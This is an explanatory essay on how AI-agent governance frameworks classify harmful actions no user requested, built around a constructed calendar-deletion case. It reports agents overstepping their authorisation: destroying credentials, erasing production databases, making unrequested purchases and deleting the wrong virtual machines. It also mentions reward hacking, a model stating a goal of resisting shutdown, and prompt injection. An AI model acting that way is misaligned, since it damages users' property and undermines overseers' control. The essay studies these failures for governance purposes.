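# How governance frameworks for AI agents classify harmful actions nobody asked for

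## What an unrequested action is

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human supervision. An unrequested action is a step an agent takes that no user, deployer (the company running the product), developer or attacker asked for. For example, an agent told to tidy one folder might also empty the folder next to it.

Harm of this kind fits poorly into older categories of computer problems, because the software has not crashed, nobody has broken in, and the person who gave the task meant well. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies, a security nonprofit and the government of Singapore have published frameworks that bear on it, but they classify it by different principles. The fault lies in a different place under a framework based on permissions than under one based on intentions. This difference can affect who investigates an incident, what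 they change afterwards and who pays.

### How an agent works

A language-model agent has two main parts: the model, which only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, which carries out the actions that the model's text requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Simplified a little, it runs like this:

1. The user states a goal. The program joins it to standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the agent's permissions, and sends all of this to the model.
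2. The model generates a plan, or at least a first step.
3. The model's reply names a tool and the input for it, such as a command that deletes a file. This is a tool call, and the program executes it.
4. The program adds the tool's output, the observation, to the text gathered so far.
5. The model receives the longer text and either requests another tool call or writes a closing message, which hands control back to the user.

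One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that closing message. Some products require human approval for particular actions before the agent takes them, while others run most calls immediately. Limits can also differ between tools in one product. Codex CLI confines its built-in command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted space on the computer, but tools that the user connects from elsewhere must have their own safeguards.

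Inside an agent's loop, a deletion the user wanted looks just like one the user would have forbidden. Both are tool calls in the same format, and the program runs each one unless a permission check stops it.

### Where the unrequested step comes in

The obvious first way to judge whether an action was requested is to look at the user's goal, because users rarely list what is off limits. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines underspecification as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how, and counts it among the characteristics that make a system more agentic. Leaving steps unspecified is also much of the point of having an agent, since one that needed every step spelled out would save little work.

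*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much stating the user's authorisation changes what agents do. The researchers gave coding agents pairs of harmless tasks whose wording was identical except for a block of text stating what the user had authorised. Anthropic's Claude Code went out of scope in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. The researchers think that an agent given the block matches its actions against the declared text and stops inferring the boundary for itself, so the 0.0% is weak evidence of good judgment. The rate in everyday work could also be quite different from 17.1%, because the researchers built traps into each scenario.

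An agent with a clear goal can still plan badly. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, lists misreading the user's intent and failing to anticipate foreseeable consequences among planning failures. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that agents may call a tool with the wrong input. *AgentDoG* also lists excessive trust in tool output as a failure, as when an agent acts on an out-of-date file listing. An agent may also complete the task and keep executing steps, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) labels "termination miss".

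An AI agent can take an unrequested action without a fault in its code. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from mistakes or bugs, and they reject the view that developers fully control what such systems do. They also insist that this does not shift responsibility away from humans.

### Misuse, hijacking and plain failure

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the problems agents cause into abuses, vulnerabilities and failures. An abuse is the use of an agent for harmful purposes. If someone tells an agent to send fraudulent invoices and it does, that is an abuse, and the harmful action is the one the person requested.

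A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker co-opt or undermine the agent. The usual route is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Here too somebody asked for the harmful action, but it was the attacker rather than the user. The action may still look the same as one nobody asked for. *AgentDoG2* (2026) bases its failure labels on observable actions, not inferred motives. Its label for scope overreach covers actions whose targets lie beyond the authorised task, account, record or directory, which would describe both a hijacked agent and an overeager one. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check what the agent read before it acted.

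Shavit and colleagues define a failure as a case where the agent misses an objective, or reaches it in an unsatisfactory or harmful manner. This covers both an agent that gives up halfway and one that finishes the job but damages something along the way. The definition does not separate unrequested actions from requested actions done badly, such as IMDA's example of an erroneous action, an appointment on the wrong date. An agent can take an unrequested action even when it completes its task perfectly.

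Qu and colleagues give a more precise definition. They call an action overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, either explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a prompt implicitly authorises.

In one of their scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files: two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The agent is authorised to delete only the junk. Three of the four agent products they illustrate also destroyed the credentials. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would count those runs as successes.

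Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI acted out of scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in, which suggests that unrequested actions are not just a weakness of the model. Qu and colleagues also cite real losses. In 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task, and in 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored on the same volume.

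### Scope creep, irreversible actions and diffuse responsibility

Scope creep occurs when an agent goes beyond the task the user gave it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term for cases where an agent completes a benign, correctly authorised task by taking additional actions nobody requested. Deleting the credentials during the tidy-up is an example.

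An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with effort or expense out of proportion to the task. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as an action for which no compensation exists or the cost of compensation is prohibitive. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is a clear example. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) puts it in its most severe class even where the sender can delete the stored message.

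Responsibility is diffuse when several parties contributed to a harm and none clearly answers for it. The older name for this is the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used that term for public officials, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies it to those who design, deploy and use agents. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how, as a result, injured people may be passed from one support channel to the next without redress.

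An AI agent usually involves three parties. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, which trains the model, the system deployer, which builds and runs the product around it, and the user, who gives the agent its task. An organisation can hold more than one role or share a role with another organisation. In their scheduling assistant example, OpenAI developed the model, OpenAI and an app company share the deployer's role, and the customer who sets the scheduling requirements is the user. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users best understand how they will use the system but may not know of limitations further back in the chain, and no single actor has the complete picture.

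### Taxonomies and lists of practices

A risk taxonomy is a set of named, defined categories of things that can go wrong. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more. The simplest use of a taxonomy is in incident reports. If two companies record the same kind of event under the same name, someone can count and compare the events. A shared name also lets a regulator or a contract make a particular party responsible for controlling a particular risk.

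Testing for a risk takes more work than naming it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that almost all taxonomies only name risks, and that a taxonomy nobody can turn into a test is just a glossary. They grade one risk, the leaking of personal data, using published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no prior example of disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Those rates convert to severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the worst severity sets the grade, an E.

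Leaks are a fairly easy case for this method, since a tester can check whether an address appeared in the output. For unrequested actions, somebody first has to write down what the task authorised. Qu and colleagues did that by hand-designing the initial scenarios and deciding in advance which actions would count as violations.

A list of practices contains things to do. Shavit and colleagues offer seven:

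- evaluate whether the agent suits the task
- constrain its actions and require approval for some of them
- set sensible default behaviour
- make its activity legible to the user
- monitor it automatically
- make its actions attributable to someone
- keep the ability to interrupt it

Each of the seven practices is something a party does or neglects, whereas each entry in a taxonomy is a kind of event. A company can follow all seven and still suffer a harmful deletion, or neglect them all and avoid one by luck. Shavit and colleagues say the practices are insufficient to fully mitigate the risks.

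Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends using its taxonomy to design agents, to probe them before launch and to give risk managers an overview. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls the revised version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could fail or be attacked. Other documents combine a classification with recommended practices. IMDA lists five types of harmful outcome, then mostly discusses what organisations should do about them. A list of practices can also imply a classification without stating one, because it directs attention to whoever did not follow them.

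### The calendar case

The calendar case is a constructed example, not a report of a real incident. Its facts are these.

An office manager asks an agent with legitimate edit rights to remove duplicate meetings. The agent mistakes a shared client calendar for a duplicate and deletes it, which sends cancellation emails to 40 clients. The company has 30 days to restore the calendar, but nobody can recall the emails.

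One company made the model, a second built the product, and a third, the office manager's employer, uses it. No attacker is involved.

### The frameworks compared

Some of the frameworks changed during 2026. Singapore's gained material on third-party agents and on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, in an update that Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The security nonprofit OWASP (2026) now ranks excessive agency, its term for an agent with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, third among the main risks of language-model applications. In order of first publication, the frameworks are:

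- June 2023: *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, on degrees of agency.
- August 2023, latest edition September 2026: the Top 10 for LLM Applications, by OWASP, a ranked list of security risks.
- December 2023: *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, on what each party should do.
- August 2024: the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that now holds more than 1,700 risks.
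- April 2025: Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which separates mistakes from misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend.
- April 2025, version 2.0 June 2026: the *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, by Microsoft, on safety and security failures.
- January 2026, updated May 2026: the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by IMDA, guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

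## Sorting by how autonomous the system is

One way to classify a harmful action is by the kind of system that took it. On this view, harm nobody asked for comes from giving software an open-ended goal and the means to act on it, and this harm should increase as goals become more open-ended and systems gain more means to act. Chan and colleagues argued this in 2023, before most of today's agent products existed.

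Their argument starts from how developers build machine-learning systems. A developer chooses an objective and a training method, and the system finds its own way to meet the objective. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that looked confusing at the time. Because a program can search more widely than a person, it can find better solutions, but also harmful ones that nobody thought to rule out.

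Chan and colleagues also expect agency to keep increasing, because companies save money when software needs less supervision and militaries worry about rivals moving first. Some of the relevant abilities, such as reasoning in steps, appeared in language models without anyone deliberately building them. If nobody can list in advance which actions will go wrong, it makes sense for regulators to monitor agency, since it makes unexpected actions possible and they can monitor it before the first accident.

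### Four characteristics

Agency comes in degrees for Chan and colleagues, as it does for Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI. Four characteristics tend to increase it, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification** is, as before, how much of the method a system can work out for itself.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
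- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this once it is given the topic. This saves the user work, but the user no longer decides which papers are relevant.

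Autonomy is narrower than agency in this scheme and corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but not agentic. Later writers mostly use "autonomy" to mean all the characteristics of agency together.

In the calendar case, underspecification is high because the office manager asked the agent to remove duplicates but left it to decide what counted as one. Directness of impact is also high, because the deletion took effect and the emails went out without anyone checking first. Goal-directedness is harder to score. "No duplicates left" is a countable target, but the facts don't show that the agent was maximising anything. Long-term planning is low, since tidying a calendar takes only a few steps.

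Two of the four characteristics therefore explain most of the incident: underspecification allowed the mistake, and directness of impact let it reach 40 clients. Chan and colleagues also compare AI systems to the agents of principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone delegates a task to a party with different information and incentives. The comparison fits here too, because the office manager presumably knew what the client calendar was for, and the agent lacked that information.

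All four scores would be the same if the agent had done the job perfectly, because they describe the system and its setup. They help people decide beforehand how closely to watch an agent, but they cannot distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the user would have forbidden.

### The harms Chan and colleagues expect

Chan and colleagues discuss three classes of harm. The first is systemic and delayed harm, which spreads through society or shows up long after its cause. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also worry about recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over long periods. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users want, and the combined effect of many minor recommendations could do lasting damage.

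Collective disempowerment is the loss of a community's ability to govern itself. It could happen if people let systems whose long-run plans nobody understands take over functions such as setting taxes. Power could also become even more concentrated among the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms, a group Chan and colleagues call the "coding elite", using a borrowed term.

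The last class is harms yet to be identified, which may come from behaviours that emerge as systems become more agentic.

Chan and colleagues have no separate class for a single unrequested action. The 40 clients in the calendar case get their cancellations at once, so the harm is not delayed, and one office's lost meetings are not systemic. Thousands of similar deletions might be systemic, but the class would then cover the pattern, not any one deletion. Nor has anyone lost the power to govern themselves. Reward hacking and the pursuit of instrumental goals, which Chan and colleagues discuss under harms yet to be identified, are the closest matches.

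Reward hacking happens when a system exploits its reward signal, the score it is trained to maximise, and achieves a goal in an unforeseen and perhaps undesirable way. The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Programmers trained a system to maximise the game score, intending it to complete the course, but the boat drove off the track and kept turning in circles, which earned a high score without finishing the race. Chan and colleagues add that a larger model or longer training can increase reward hacking abruptly, because a more capable system is better at finding loopholes.

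The boat's circling was certainly unrequested. The calendar agent's case is different because nothing suggests that deleting the client calendar earned it a better score. The deletion would be reward hacking if, for example, a developer had rewarded the agent in training for shorter calendars and it had learned to delete whatever it could. Qu and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from the overeager actions they measure because an agent can overstep a clear boundary even when there is no reward to game.

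An instrumental goal is one that helps a system reach some other goal. Money and power over other people are useful for almost any purpose, so a system might seek them without being told to. The evidence for this was thin in 2023. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which more reinforcement learning (training by reward) made a language model more likely to express such goals, including the goal of persuading its operator not to shut it off, but they point out that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. The calendar agent, though, gained no money or power. It picked the wrong calendar while pursuing the office manager's goal.

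### Agency and ordinary mistakes

Earlier writers on accountability named bugs as one reason why people lack full control of software, and they counted faulty modelling assumptions and poor model performance as bugs. Chan and colleagues keep agency separate from bugs, and CoastRunners shows why that distinction is still useful. The boat did what its training rewarded, so a programmer could have checked every line of the game and found nothing broken, and better debugging would not prevent that kind of unexpected behaviour.

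But the distinction leaves out a large middle ground, which includes the calendar case. Mistaking one calendar for another is bad model performance, so it is a bug in the broad sense. If a search tool had made the same mistake, the office manager would have seen a wrong result and ignored it, but an agent made it, and 40 clients received cancellations. The harm required both the mistake and the system's agency, and Chan and colleagues have no category for that combination.

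### Responsibility and the word "agency"

Chan and colleagues explain why humans stay responsible for what an agentic system does by comparing the people behind it to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The employer can be blamed even though the employee acted. Negligent hiring concerns a decision made before the harm, so the comparison draws attention to whoever chose the agent and put it to work. In the calendar case, three companies made such choices, and the comparison does not settle which of them is the employer. Chan and colleagues add that blaming individuals is not enough, because economic incentives and company culture also push developers to release systems.

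Some critics reject the vocabulary altogether and call AI agency a myth that hides human choices. They argue that describing software in human terms encourages people to believe that AI systems came about without human intervention, and that it obscures the often exploitative labour the systems depend on. "The agent deleted the calendar" is a fair example, because the sentence is true but leaves out the company that allowed deletions without confirmation.

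Chan and colleagues strongly agree with these concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if people decide in advance that no AI system can have agency, they will not be able to recognise when they are giving up their own. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI agency is impossible by definition, but a less convincing one to the worry about language, because a careful definition in an academic paper has little influence on how a company words its incident report.

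Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, are wary of the word "agency" for another reason. Philosophers usually explain agency through mental states such as beliefs and desires, which AI systems are not known to have, so Mitchell and colleagues prefer to write about autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep "agency" but define it without requiring human-like mental states. All three papers discuss much the same systems, so the choice of word probably matters more for how people describe an incident than for which products a regulator would cover.

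### Scales of autonomy

Chan and colleagues suggested a threshold of agency above which a system could not operate in sectors such as energy, finance or health care, but they did not provide a scale for measuring it. (Chan's later work went in more practical directions, including ways to identify agents and undo their actions.) Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, adapted one with five levels:

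| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what input |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

Their main claim is that risks to people increase as users cede more control. They collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, identified 14 values at stake, such as privacy and accuracy, and judged how rising autonomy would affect each one. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level, while others grow with autonomy. For some values, such as efficiency, the benefits and the risks can both grow. The claim rests on a reasoned reading of the literature, and the paper doesn't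 report how often systems at each level went wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss unrequested actions under several of the values. Under flexibility, they warn of "unintended problematic actions" by agents that connect to many other systems. Their example is an agent that could drain a bank account it has access to. Under safety, they note that operations that seem safe individually can be harmful in combination. A small example is a deletion that automatically triggers 40 emails.

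Their treatment of accuracy covers what Chan and colleagues left out. A language model makes errors at every level. When it can call tools, an error may lead it to choose the wrong one, and over many steps the errors compound. On this account, the model caused the calendar agent's mistake, and the agent's autonomy made it worse.

In an appendix on what agents can do, Mitchell and colleagues illustrate proactivity with a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running low, without the owner's knowledge. They present this unrequested purchase as a feature, but the owner could welcome it or object to it, depending on what they had agreed to. The system is equally autonomous in both cases, so the two would rank the same on any scale of autonomy.

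The ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose covers only the top level. They argue for human control partly by citing a 1980 false alarm, in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The ban would not affect the calendar agent, which sits one level down because it chooses among functions that its developers supplied. Coding agents are harder to place because they write and run new code, which matches the top level, but the paper's fuller definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", and many coding agents run inside a sandbox, which may count as such a constraint.

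Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and borrows from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. In their view, autonomy helps determine how much oversight an agent needs, and efficacy helps determine how much risk it poses.

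Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples show why it is useful to rate autonomy and efficacy separately. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy, so sorting by autonomy alone would group them together. But AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, so its efficacy is E.1, while Claude can operate a computer and gets E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that the same model can have a very different profile once someone adds tools or moves it to a new setting. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless developers have contained the system's efficacy, limited its capabilities and aligned it robustly.

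The paper barely covers unrequested actions. Its definition of A.4 mentions "aberrant behaviour" as an occasion for human oversight but doesn't define the phrase. The calendar agent is probably an A.3, a level at which a system does most tasks independently but relies on its user for critical decisions. Cancelling meetings with 40 clients looks like a critical decision, and the agent made it alone. A level like A.3 describes how an agent and its user should divide up decisions, but not when the agent will misjudge which ones are critical.

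### Testing the view

The evidence from 2026 that autonomy makes each unrequested action more damaging is stronger than the evidence that it makes such actions more frequent.

The best evidence that autonomy affects how often agents take out-of-scope actions is the low rate Qu and colleagues found in OpenHands, the coding product that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the three more permissive products, 74.8% against 69.9% to 73.5%. Its figures exclude runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they are, and the products differ in other ways besides how often they ask. Still, the difference in out-of-scope actions is large and in the expected direction, so it should count as some evidence of an effect.

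Autonomy was not the only influence. Inside Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more than twice as often as another model, MiniMax-M2.7, which did so in 11.8% of runs. Both ran in the same product, so its permission settings cannot explain the gap. Qu and colleagues conclude that the cautious product reduced overstepping of all kinds without shifting it towards different kinds of action. That would mean autonomy affects how often agents overstep more than the kinds of harmful action they take. But the numbers are too small to rely on, because the lowest OpenHands rate amounts to about one run.

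General capability is no better a predictor. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested models on 30 tasks, each with and without a stated boundary. Success rates ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and the estimated share of runs that broke the boundary ranged from 13.3% to 65.6%. A model's ability to do a task did not reliably indicate whether it would stay within limits. This matters for Chan and colleagues' argument because they expect agency to rise as models become more capable.

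Incident records allow a broader test of whether each level of autonomy brings its own dangers, because they show whether different failures occur at different levels. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure and two bands of autonomy, and found all 12 types in both bands. In the low band, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes. In the high band, the system leads and the user delegates, approves or observes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, describes risks roughly as if they differ by level, with over-reliance at level 1 and targeted manipulation at level 2.

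The type closest to an unrequested action is "boundary violation", in which a system reaches further or does more than the user thought they had delegated. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, though she could discard the image. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it had already charged the journalist's card about $31 for a dozen.

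These shares of the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents are based on the counts that Wang and colleagues report. An incident can involve several types of failure.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 38% | 38% |
| Error goes unnoticed | 25% | 16% |
| User cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the system | 10% | 15% |
| No chance to intervene in time | 1% | 22% |
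| No effective repair | 5% | 8% |

Boundary violations make up the same share of incidents in both autonomy bands. The largest difference is in whether anyone had a chance to intervene. Wang and colleagues warn against inferring anything from the size of such differences, because the data include only publicly reported incidents. The definitions also explain part of the difference, since a user who is present at every step has more chances to object. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if autonomy mainly affected the consequences of overstepping.

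*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a second collection, catalogued 487 public reports of agent-related events. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share involving real harm was 8% for both assistants and systems that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

Kumar and colleagues rightly say that this does not show an effect of autonomy. The registry mixes incidents with weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or disclosed, usually before anyone came to harm. These weaknesses make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. Among failures with no attacker, which include unrequested actions, the gradient disappears. Real harm occurred in all five cases involving assistants or systems that need approval, in 16 of 17 involving semi-autonomous systems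 and in 13 of 16 involving fully autonomous ones. Harmless failures seldom reach the public record, so these high shares do not mean that failures nearly always do harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives them little reason to play down the danger of autonomous agents.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that, after controlling for the type of harm, the odds of someone stopping a harmful AI system were about three times as high for autonomous systems as for non-agentic ones. About two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, so the result may not apply well to office software.

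In the calendar case, a less autonomous agent might well have made the same mistake, but it would have proposed deleting the client calendar first, and the office manager could have said no. That check is useful, although Wang and colleagues caution that people can start approving requests without really reviewing them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) draws the line at the level where agents begin to carry out steps themselves, because from that level on, their failures are harmful actions rather than bad advice. Its levels measure what an organisation allows an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is capable of, so the calendar agent's level reflects somebody's decision to let it delete without asking.

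## Sorting by who could have prevented the harm

Another way to classify an unrequested action is by who could have prevented it. Whoever set the calendar agent's permissions could have required it to ask before deleting anything, the office manager could have named the calendars to tidy, and the developer of a better model might have enabled it to recognise the client calendar. Any of these would probably have prevented the harm to the 40 clients. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in 2023, asking which practices could prevent harm from agents and at what stage of building and using an agent people should adopt them.

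The approach suits unrequested actions because nobody involved wanted the harm, so an investigator has no motive to find. The investigator can still establish which safeguards existed and who could have added another. This shows what a person or company can change before the next incident.

The approach also doesn't require anyone to understand the model very well. Shavit and colleagues say that the science of predicting a model's behaviour from its training is in its infancy, and that a developer cannot guarantee to deployers and users how a model will behave. They therefore looked for practices that work however the developer trained the model. If nobody can promise that a model will never misjudge a calendar, it makes sense to ask who could catch the mistake.

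### Where unrequested actions fit

The white paper distinguishes abuses, vulnerabilities and failures, roughly by whether a user, an attacker or nobody wanted the harm. Unrequested actions therefore count as failures, but so does ordinary underperformance, such as giving up halfway through a task. A company that counted its failures this way would learn little about how often its agents overstep.

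Shavit and colleagues define all three terms in one footnote and don't divide failures any further. They come closest with user-alignment, their term for an AI model or system's propensity to follow the goals its user specifies, which they mention alongside reliability as something a developer could improve. The two terms could distinguish an agent that does the right task badly (low reliability) from one that pursues something else (low user-alignment).

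The definition covers only the goals a user specifies, which is a problem for unrequested actions. The office manager asked the agent to remove duplicates and never said to keep the client calendar. An agent could follow the stated goal and still do harm that the user would have ruled out if asked. User-alignment does not prevent abuse either, since a perfectly user-aligned agent would send fraudulent invoices for anyone who requested them. Shavit and colleagues accept that agents may need to refuse a user who intends harm.

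### The plane ticket

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Shavit and colleagues name four parties that could have prevented the harm. The same list applies to the calendar case, with the calendar service in place of the airline.

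| Party | Plane ticket | Calendar case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Make the model more reliable and better user-aligned | Train the model to tell shared calendars from duplicates |
| System deployer | Stop the agent from acting without explicit approval | Ask before the agent deletes a whole calendar |
| User | Never let an unreliable agent make purchases | Say which calendars the agent should tidy |
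| Outside business | Require a person's consent to the purchase | Ask a person to confirm before emailing 40 clients |

In November 2026 United went further than the example suggests and banned AI agents from booking flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Those reasons have little to do with unwanted tickets, but an effective ban would have stopped the Japan purchase, along with bookings that customers wanted. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) that Amazon also stops agents from buying on its platform.

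Since all four parties could have done something, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues warn that, at worst, people may hold a party responsible for an outcome it could not reasonably have prevented. They want at least one human entity (a person, corporation or other legal entity) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so the AI system cannot be solely accountable. This excludes harm that somebody has already made good, for example by refunding the ticket, and society-wide effects like job losses, which they discuss separately.

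Their reason is that if none of the four parties expects to pay for the ticket, none has much incentive to pay for a safeguard. They also want accountability to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm as efficiently as possible, which suggests holding responsible whoever could have prevented it most easily. Shavit and colleagues don't rank the parties, but the deployer is a good candidate in both examples. Asking the user to confirm a purchase or a calendar deletion takes a few seconds, whereas making a model reliably understand what people want is a research problem. The deployer's advantage shrinks if the product has to ask about everything, because the user then loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

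A party that could have prevented a harm did not necessarily have a duty to do so. To establish such duties, Shavit and colleagues propose that society agree on baseline practices for prudent developers, deployers and users, and they offer their seven practices as building blocks. After an incident, an investigator could then ask who had departed from the baseline in a way that let the harm happen.

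### Checking that the agent suits the task

Before relying on an agent, the deployer or user should check that it can do the task reliably in the conditions where it will be used. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent may need to get many steps right in a row, so even a small chance of error at each step can make overall failure likely.

They give no figures, but a simple calculation (not theirs) shows the size of the effect. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Raising reliability to 99.9% per step increases that chance to about 90%.

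Real steps are not independent. An agent may notice an error and correct it, or it may build on a wrong assumption and make further errors. Most errors are harmless, such as a search that finds nothing. If only one error in 100 is a harmful unrequested action, the agent with 99% reliability would take such an action in about 1% of its 100-step tasks. A company that ran 10,000 of these tasks a month could expect about 100 harmful incidents.

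One remedy is testing the parts of a task separately. Shavit and colleagues describe an early deployer whose agent solved problems with Amazon's cloud service. The deployer divided the work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and wrote tests for each. If a task has too many parts to test, they suggest starting with high-risk actions such as financial transactions. An agent that handles each part well may still fail to combine them reliably, so they see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

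A test can reveal an unrequested action only if the test environment contains something the agent could wrongly damage. If the deployer had tested the calendar agent on accounts with no shared calendars, it might have passed every test. Qu and colleagues' folder-tidying scenario exposed the problem because it included a valuable credentials file next to the junk. Shavit and colleagues accept that many real events are hard to anticipate, a difficulty that also slowed the deployment of self-driving cars. They say deployers and users may have to rely more on the other practices while testing is this immature.

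### Setting default behaviour

Because users leave so much unsaid, Shavit and colleagues suggest that model developers give agents common-sense background preferences, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". An agent with no information about a particular user could favour the least disruptive action that achieves the goal. It could also ask when it is unsure what the user wants, especially if the answer would change what it does. Users should often be able to override these defaults.

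Of the seven practices, this one is the most relevant to unrequested actions because it governs what the agent does when its instructions don't cover a situation. An agent that avoided both spending and disruption would not have bought the plane ticket. In the calendar case, the least disruptive action might have been to hide a suspected duplicate or to remove repeated meetings one at a time. Either would probably have spared the clients. One weakness of the rule is that the agent has to predict how disruptive an action will be. Deleting a calendar looks like a small change to an agent that doesn't consider the emails the deletion triggers.

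A rule to ask when unsure might not have helped, because the agent mistook the client calendar for a duplicate and nothing in the facts suggests that it registered any doubt. Such a rule will miss mistakes the agent makes confidently, which is a reason to also require confirmation for certain kinds of action, however sure the agent appears.

Too many questions make an agent tedious to use, and some require the user to reveal sensitive information. Knowing more about a user also doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue the right goal. Shavit and colleagues cite AI systems that pander to users by repeating what the users seem to believe. They leave open how to balance conflicting defaults, and who is responsible for instilling defaults when a model is used in a product its developer didn't anticipate.

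OpenAI's later experience suggests that good defaults are hard to instil. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a model that interpreted instructions too permissively in coding work, treating anything the user had not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed. This is close to the opposite of preferring the least disruptive action.

In one internal incident, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI says such behaviour was more common than with the previous model, GPT-5.5, but still rare.

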